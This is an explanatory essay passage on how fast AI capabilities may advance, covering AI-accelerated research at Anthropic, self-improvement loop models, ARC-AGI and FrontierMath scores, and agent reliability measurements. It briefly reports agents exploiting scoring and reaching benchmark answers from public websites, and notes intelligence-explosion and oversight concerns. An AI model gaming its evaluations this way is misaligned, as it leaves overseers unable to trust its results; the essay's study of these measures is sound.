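Some improvements, such as reinforcement learning on mathematical and programming problems, affect far more than one weakness. A computer checks the answers, so nobody has to write out a worked solution or grade each attempt. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training had raised one model's score on a school mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%.

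It is less clear how far such gains extend to tasks that computers cannot check. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones on which economic output depends. They think progress could speed up in mathematics, programming and similar fields while staying slow in messier work. This fits Sutskever's comparison with the over-practised student. On that view, reinforcement learning can raise skill abruptly without closing the generalisation gap.

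A harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can change even faster because developers don't have to alter the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that no practical adjustment to a model can make it handle some unfamiliar inputs. Some of these require information that was never in the training data, such as yesterday's news or a private document, and others require exact computation, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers.

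Their proposed system diagnoses why an input is unfamiliar and chooses a response, such as a web search, a calculator or a request for human help. It then checks the result and tries again if the check fails. Wang and colleagues also prove formally that such a system can handle more inputs than the model alone, but they acknowledge that the result is tautological. The proof shows only that a system with extra resources can do whatever those resources allow.

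The proof therefore doesn't establish how large the gain would be in practice. Diagnosis is likely to be the hard part, since models often give fluent wrong answers to questions they cannot handle. A good harness could still spread very quickly, because developers can connect a new tool to existing models, including ones that anyone can download, without waiting for a new training run.

Learning on the job would be a much larger change. Mollick says a major source of jaggedness is that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. An accountant who learns how one client keeps its books still remembers the next year, whereas a model has to rely on notes or start again.

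If developers solved this problem, they could in principle merge what different copies of a model had learned and share it with every copy, because the copies have the same trained parameters. Human employees cannot simply transfer their experience to one another. A thousand copies working for one week would accumulate about 19 years of experience between them. The slow, sector-by-sector learning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect could then happen in many sectors at once.

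Patel takes this possibility seriously but doubts that it will happen suddenly. In his December 2025 essay on AI progress, he expected companies to release early versions of on-the-job learning within a year, and human-level versions perhaps five to ten years after that. He compares this to models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. There are also practical obstacles, since clients may refuse to let a developer pool what a model learned from their confidential files, and a mistaken lesson would spread to every copy along with the useful ones. These are good reasons to expect an imperfect first version, but weaker reasons to expect slow improvement after that, because a system that learns from its work would also produce more of the experience it learns from.

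### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI could also shorten the search for all of these improvements. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, sets out the hypothesis that an AI system able to handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new models, would build a better system, which would build a better one still. Progress might then become extremely fast.

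In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measures of who does the company's research, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

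Anthropic defined "led" using a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without any human in the loop. Work counts as led by AI at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates under close direction, but none was at level 5.

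These figures measure who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If the quarter of tasks that Claude leads are routine, and people still make the few decisions that matter most, research may speed up only a little. The figures also rely on an AI system to assess AI's contribution, since an agent based on Claude classified the 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*.

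The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was also very uncertain.

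Part of METR's evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

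The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out the view that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Sceptics had reason to hold that view, because publicly released models did not clearly show that progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz was never persuaded by it but accepts that it was a valid reading of the public record. METR also found that a public risk report from Anthropic in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

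METR's finding has serious limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement in other work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

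Staff estimates are much less reliable than the benchmark data. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Research need not speed up as much. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant explained that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

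### Can the loop sustain itself?

Faster research is not necessarily runaway research. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps progressing faster even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Their model follows a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

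return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate the gain in capability at about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. The loop would therefore sustain itself if one extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

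The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 ECI points that Anthropic's models had risen since the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, which gives about 9% per point. They think even that is too high, because people tend to overstate their own gains. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

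At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total approaching 2.4%. A loop well below the threshold can thus more than double the long-run effect of an improvement without causing runaway improvement. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration is therefore compatible with the lower estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR.

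Several things could weaken the loop. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes only one of them more efficient, it can at most halve the total computing power needed. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like this to produce temporary "growth spurts". New algorithms may also need more computing power to test, or better data than developers have. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

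The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how long each cycle takes, as well as on how strong the feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows the conditions under which a loop would accelerate, but each cycle takes time because somebody has to develop, train and deploy the next model. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and treats it as pivotal but neglected. It also argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same kind of delay, along with the tendency of improvements to become harder as capability advances.

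Society could run short of time without anything so extreme, since doubling the pace of progress could halve the time left to build a defence. But faster progress on well-specified tasks may bring dangerous abilities within reach before it closes the generalisation gap. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They add that narrow progress could lead to broad progress if a system built to improve benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn efficiently while in use.

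### What each mechanism would look like beforehand

If steady improvement causes a leap on long tasks, evaluators should see progress on short tasks well beforehand. Under the constant-error model, a system that completes a 70-step task only 1% of the time already completes a 10-step task about 54% of the time. Evaluators can also let a system attempt the long task many times and measure how often it succeeds at least once. If neither short tasks nor repeated attempts showed improvement before a leap, some other mechanism would explain it better.

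Before developers remove a bottleneck, a system should already look strong on nearly every part of a job but still need people to step in repeatedly at the same point. Average scores would hide this pattern, so evaluators would have to record where people step in. They could then identify which jobs are vulnerable to abrupt automation, but not when it will happen. Mollick expects little warning before a company removes the bottleneck.

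A new training method should show up first in small experiments, as improvement on tasks that nobody trained the model to do. The clearest sign of on-the-job learning would be a system that got steadily better at one job over several weeks without its developer retraining it, especially if it then learned its next job faster. Evaluators can test how much the harness, the software around a model, matters by running the same model in different harnesses. Large differences in the results would mean that the model has abilities that a better harness could bring out at any time.

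If AI research accelerates, the signs should appear inside companies before the public sees the resulting products. They would include a growing gap between internal and released models, shorter development cycles and faster progress from the same number of researchers and chips. Full automation would be too late a signal. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. The most direct test would be to give a slightly better model to randomly chosen researchers and measure how much more they achieved. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a gain of 15% per ECI point.

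Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a wider set of measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research and whether human oversight keeps pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It argues that better indicators would help, but the public currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

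## Tests on unfamiliar problems

Researchers can measure part of the generalisation gap directly by giving people and AI systems problems that are new to both. The best-known tests are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet based on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Its three versions were released in 2019, March 2025 and March 2026. AI systems did badly on each version at first and far better later, and in September 2026 one model came close to a perfect score on the newest. Some people take this as evidence that the gap is closing quickly, while others think AI companies have become good at raising scores on particular tests.

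### From coloured grids to games without instructions

A version 1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. Each pair shows a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In an invented example, the first "before" grid is black with the blue outline of a square in the middle, and in the "after" grid the black cells inside the square have turned yellow. The second pair has two blue outlines near the edges, a complete rectangle whose inside has turned yellow and a shape with a gap in one side whose inside is still black. The rule must be to fill any area that blue completely encloses. It can't be to fill every black cell that touches blue, because the cells just outside the first square touch blue and are still black. It also can't be to fill the middle of the grid, because the rectangle in the second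 pair is near the edge. If the new grid contains a closed L-shape and a square with a gap, the solver should fill only the L-shape.

The puzzle requires hardly any knowledge beyond the ideas of an object, an inside and an outside. Chollet limited the test to basic ideas like these so that education, or a huge training set, would help little. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the test's newest version. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

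Version 2 has the same format but needs more reasoning steps, and people take about 300 seconds. In a harder form of the example, a small key in one corner might show which colour to use for each shape, so the solver would have to recognise the key as instructions before filling anything.

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out what each key does, which shapes are dangerous and what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

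### Hidden games and human scores

Developers could train a model on the test problems if they could see them, so the designers keep the official ones private. For version 2 they published about ten practice puzzles for every private one, but for version 3 they published only 25 games and kept 110 private. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The foundation's official leaderboard leaves out scores on the public games because a program can get 100% on them by replaying recordings of human players.

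Answers in versions 1 and 2 are simply right or wrong. In version 3 the score also depends on how many actions the system takes:

credit for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A system that needs twice that number gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%, although the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human figure. Later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the system won 60% of the games.

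When ARC Prize (2026) released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, it announced that humans score 100%. This means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed each game at their first attempt. A typical person scores lower. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public and gives detailed results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25 games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

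OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same recordings that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is consistent with the completion rate. eWeek reported a human average of 60% on version 2, although *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it is unclear which puzzles this average covers. So an AI system can score higher than the average person on these tests and still fall well short of "human" performance as the foundation defines it.

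### How scores have risen

Most approaches made little progress on version 1 for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did not help much.

Two changes in 2024 raised scores on the test. Competitors began to adjust a model's parameters while it worked on the test, which brought the top score in that year's competition to 53.5%. OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering, and o3 achieved a breakthrough score in December.

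On version 2, these systems' scores fell almost to zero. In March 2025, eWeek reported that o1-pro had solved 1% of the puzzles, and o3 later scored 3%. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, one participant cited that result as evidence against artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving very soon. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

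On version 3, models again started from almost nothing, but this time they improved within months. These are scores on the hidden games with the foundation's standard harness:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

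The March score was originally 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then changed its human baseline from the second-best player to the median player, which raised scores slightly.

Astra's result also depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. It is odd that Astra scored higher with reasoning off than at the low setting, and this suggests that a single run is not a very precise measurement.

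### Why the same model scored 99.9%

ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same hidden games. The difference comes from what the harness lets the model remember.

OpenAI had described the problem in July using GPT-5.6 Sol. Its models reason privately before each move. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the move and keeps only the record of play and any notes the model wrote. The model therefore has to work out the game again every turn from what was kept. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also starts deleting the oldest part.

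The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI offers its customers. One preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarises older material instead of deleting it when the record gets too long. With these features turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Astra's best score on the hidden games rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000.

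Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, well above its best result in the standard harness. The model has little private reasoning to preserve in that setting, so most of the gain presumably came from a better record of the game.

The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and the adapter is therefore closer to the conditions of the human tests. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they are all tested the same way. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about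 two months, which is still a very large gain.

Some harnesses raise scores by giving the model strategies that people worked out for it. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer, provided testers report them along with the cost, but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark.

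An August headline from Four Signals, *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that the model reached 100% inside an Nvidia agent system called AVO, but does not specify whether the games were public or hidden. If they were public, the result would be weak evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

### A similar rise in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the latter score to 98%.

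Between those two scores, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, since a correct answer to a faulty problem can be marked wrong. But the corrections can't explain most of the increase. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, and the best model scored 5%.

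This test is also weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than ARC-AGI-3 is. Its problems are new to the model, but mathematics is one of the subjects that developers train models on most heavily.

### Is the gap closing, or only the tests?

The main evidence that the gap has narrowed is how efficiently Astra played. In the adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a demanding comparison because the median counts only people who completed the level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it eventually won. Its president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement that OpenAI published.

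Astra also appeared to learn the rules rather than find solutions by chance. It kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did. In a separate test, where ARC Prize let it write and run code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze game, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements.

Chollet had already said in March, when the best models scored below 1%, that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Statements like this, made in advance, are more useful than interpretations people offer after seeing the scores.

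The opposing case starts from the drop in scores at each new version. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* emphasised that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on versions 1 and 2 but only 7.8% on version 3. If the high scores had reflected a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, the model should have done much better on version 3. The harness explains some of the drop but probably not all of it, because the same model scored only 38.3% on the easier public games even when it could remember its reasoning.

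Targeted training could explain why so little carried over. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the style of the test, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles cover the possibilities so densely that few of the test's private puzzles are really unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the same numbers for colours as ARC puzzles do (3 for green, for example), although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test.

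There is similar but weaker evidence for ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and ARC Prize attributes the model's large lead there to stronger logical reasoning. But when Guanghan Ning tried it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, it tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and it improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, its output gave the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this genre of game, though he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

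The scores would still be meaningful if a model had trained on the genre. The foundation's designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs, so a model that practised on imitations would still have to transfer what it had learned to hidden games with new rules. That is a real form of generalisation, but narrower than handling a kind of task for which neither the model nor its developer has prepared.

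The designers also aim for these drops, which makes them less informative. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for whatever current models do worst will produce a test with low initial scores as long as models are still weak at some tasks that humans find easy. The drop in March 2026 therefore proves that the gap had not closed completely, but it doesn't show how much was left.

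### Time and cost

If the gap is closing faster, AI systems should take less time to score well on each new test. They took about five years to score above 50% on version 1, about nine months on version 2, and just over five months on version 3 with the standard harness. Judging by these dates, the time available to react to a low score is shrinking quickly.

But three tests are too few to establish a trend, and their circumstances differed. The prize money grew from $20,000 in 2020 to $2 million in 2026, and by 2025 the four largest American developers were all reporting their models' ARC scores. The foundation had also released a preview of version 3 in July 2025, with three public games. The best entry in the preview competition used a small neural network built for the purpose and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Counting from that preview, version 3 lasted almost 14 months, longer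 than version 2. Developers may simply have started work on version 3 earlier.

On version 2, costs fell even faster than scores rose. In March 2025, o1-pro scored 1% at a cost of $200 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, compared with about $17 in the human tests. Toner's adaptation buffer depends on the same pattern of falling costs.

People are still much cheaper on version 3. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If AI costs fall as they did on version 2, this advantage could disappear within a year or so, but there are no comparable price data over time for version 3 yet.

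Whichever reading is right, a low score on a new test gives little assurance that society has years to prepare. Anyone who concluded that it did from the 0.50% score in March 2026 would have been out of date by September. A high score is limited evidence too. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### What would separate the two readings

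The strongest evidence for a general improvement would be a high score on the first day of a new kind of test. If the designers had kept the format secret, a first-day score of, say, 50% would be very hard to attribute to targeted training. Testers would also need to let models keep their memory between steps. As anecdotal evidence, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a great deal about its predecessor.

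A low first-day score would be harder to interpret, because designers check what AI finds difficult when they choose problems. It would mean more if the problems came from people who had never checked. Researchers could also compare models from before and after a test's format became public, using both that test and a private one like Witness. Equal gains on the two would suggest general improvement, while a much larger gain on the public test would suggest preparation for that format.

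Tests of work that a computer cannot easily score would be especially useful. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough knowledge and developers have an exact way to check answers. If that is right, models should progress rapidly on ARC games and FrontierMath problems, which both have such a check. Equally rapid progress on work without one would be evidence against the argument.

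The next version of ARC-AGI may provide some of this evidence. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that work on version 4 had begun by March 2026 and that the foundation planned a version 5. In September, ARC Prize was still considering what its next generation of tests should measure, including recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. A computer can't score open-ended work by checking for a win, so the foundation would first need a reliable way to score it.

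## Reliability and task length

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, but not whether it would succeed again tomorrow, with differently worded instructions, or on a job that takes a day. Researchers at Princeton University, including Narayanan and Kapoor, test how dependable AI agents are by giving them the same tasks repeatedly under slightly different conditions. METR measures how long a task can be before agents usually fail. The two groups' findings seem to disagree. The Princeton group reports that agents have become only slightly more reliable since early 2024, while METR reports that the length of task they can complete doubles every few months.

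### What makes an agent reliable

An average success rate doesn't show how predictable an agent's failures are. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of an airline's customer requests correctly. One fails on every booking with several passengers and on nothing else, so the airline can send those bookings to its staff. The other fails on an unpredictable fifth of all requests, so staff have to check everything it does.

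*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators care about how a system fails as well as how often. It divides reliability into four parts. Consistency means that an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it keeps working when tools break, data formats change or users reword their requests. Predictability means that users can judge from its stated confidence when to trust it. Safety, defined narrowly, covers how often the agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm results.

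The central measure of consistency is a simple formula. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then for that task:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds in three scores only 0.04, and one that succeeds in all five scores 1. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because users know what to expect from it. The overall score is the average across tasks. An earlier version of the formula, since corrected, gave zero to every task with mixed results.

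Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's group used the remaining 26.

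The protocol calls for five runs of each task. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another AI model then read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as opening a customer's account without checking their identity.

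### What improved and what barely did

Princeton University publishes detailed scores for each model. Its pages on *Claude 3 Haiku*, the oldest model in the study, and *GPT-5.2* allow a comparison on the airline tasks across 21 months:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 |
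| Telling successes from failures | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 36% | 95% |

The largest gains are in rule-following and calibration, which compares an agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer ones were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku was very overconfident. Its calibration score of 0.33 means that its confidence and success rate differed by 67 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.2, the difference was still 27 points. The most common rule violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

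Consistency hardly changed. The two scores in the table would result if Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, with three runs per task, although the paper describes five. Whatever the number of runs, the difference is about one task. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

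Agents also remain bad at telling which of their answers are right. The fourth row of the table gives the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score about 0.5. Recent models have improved somewhat on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest do worse than earlier ones. The most accurate agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, with a success rate of 80%, scored only 0.54.

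This weakness means staff have to check many answers that are already correct. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 800 right. If its confidence perfectly separated its successes from its failures, staff would need to handle only the other 200. At 0.54, its confidence is almost no help, so staff would have to check nearly all 1,000 to find the mistakes. Calibration doesn't solve this problem. An agent that reported 80% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but staff still couldn't tell which answers to check.

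In the robustness tests, most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but oddly, many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for rewording is misleading, because the measure divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the original rate, and a model that completes only a fifth of its tasks has few successes that rewording could turn into failures.

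### How much the reliability scores can show

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. How small depends partly on the scale. Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. On the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 17% of the time and scores 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.85. The difference is modest in absolute terms, but it halves the distance to a perfect score. The weaker agent already scored above 0.9 on robustness, leaving little room for improvement.

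The consistency score also gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time. If that agent improves and succeeds in four runs out of five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would prefer the improved agent. An earlier version of Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* covered 12 agents. One that got 20% of the questions right had an outcome consistency of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for one that got 75% right, largely because the weaker agent was wrong so consistently.

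Some of the robustness tests may be too easy. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail, but according to the code in their paper, the test software retried each failed call up to three times before reporting the failure to the agent. At the stated odds of recovery, about one failure in ten would have reached the agent, or 2% of all calls. Near-perfect scores under those conditions are weak evidence of how agents cope with a serious breakdown. Some of the rewordings may also have been unfair tests. One example in the paper changes "3 checked bags" to a few bags, "three total", which is a slightly different request, though this example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results.

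Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and an AI model judged safety. Where they could, they turned off the random variation that developers often leave on to get better answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest. While preparing the final version, they found that agents had sometimes been able to reach the GAIA answers, for instance on public websites that host them, and they blocked those routes. The study doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and an agent that copes with accidental problems may still fail when attacked.

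The findings that agents give mixed results and rarely detect their own errors still hold. But the headline comparison between fast gains in capability and slow gains in reliability is less precise than it sounds, because the two scores have different scales and one can rise while the other stays flat for purely arithmetical reasons.

### How METR measures task length

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

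The researchers first pay experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task, and average the times of those who succeed. Then they have the model attempt each task about six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it earned credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve through the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

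Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is 50%), and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to replace someone for a working day. The people METR times are new to the project, like new hires or freelancers, so they take longer than someone who knows it well. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the overall quality of their work instead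 of using automatic tests.

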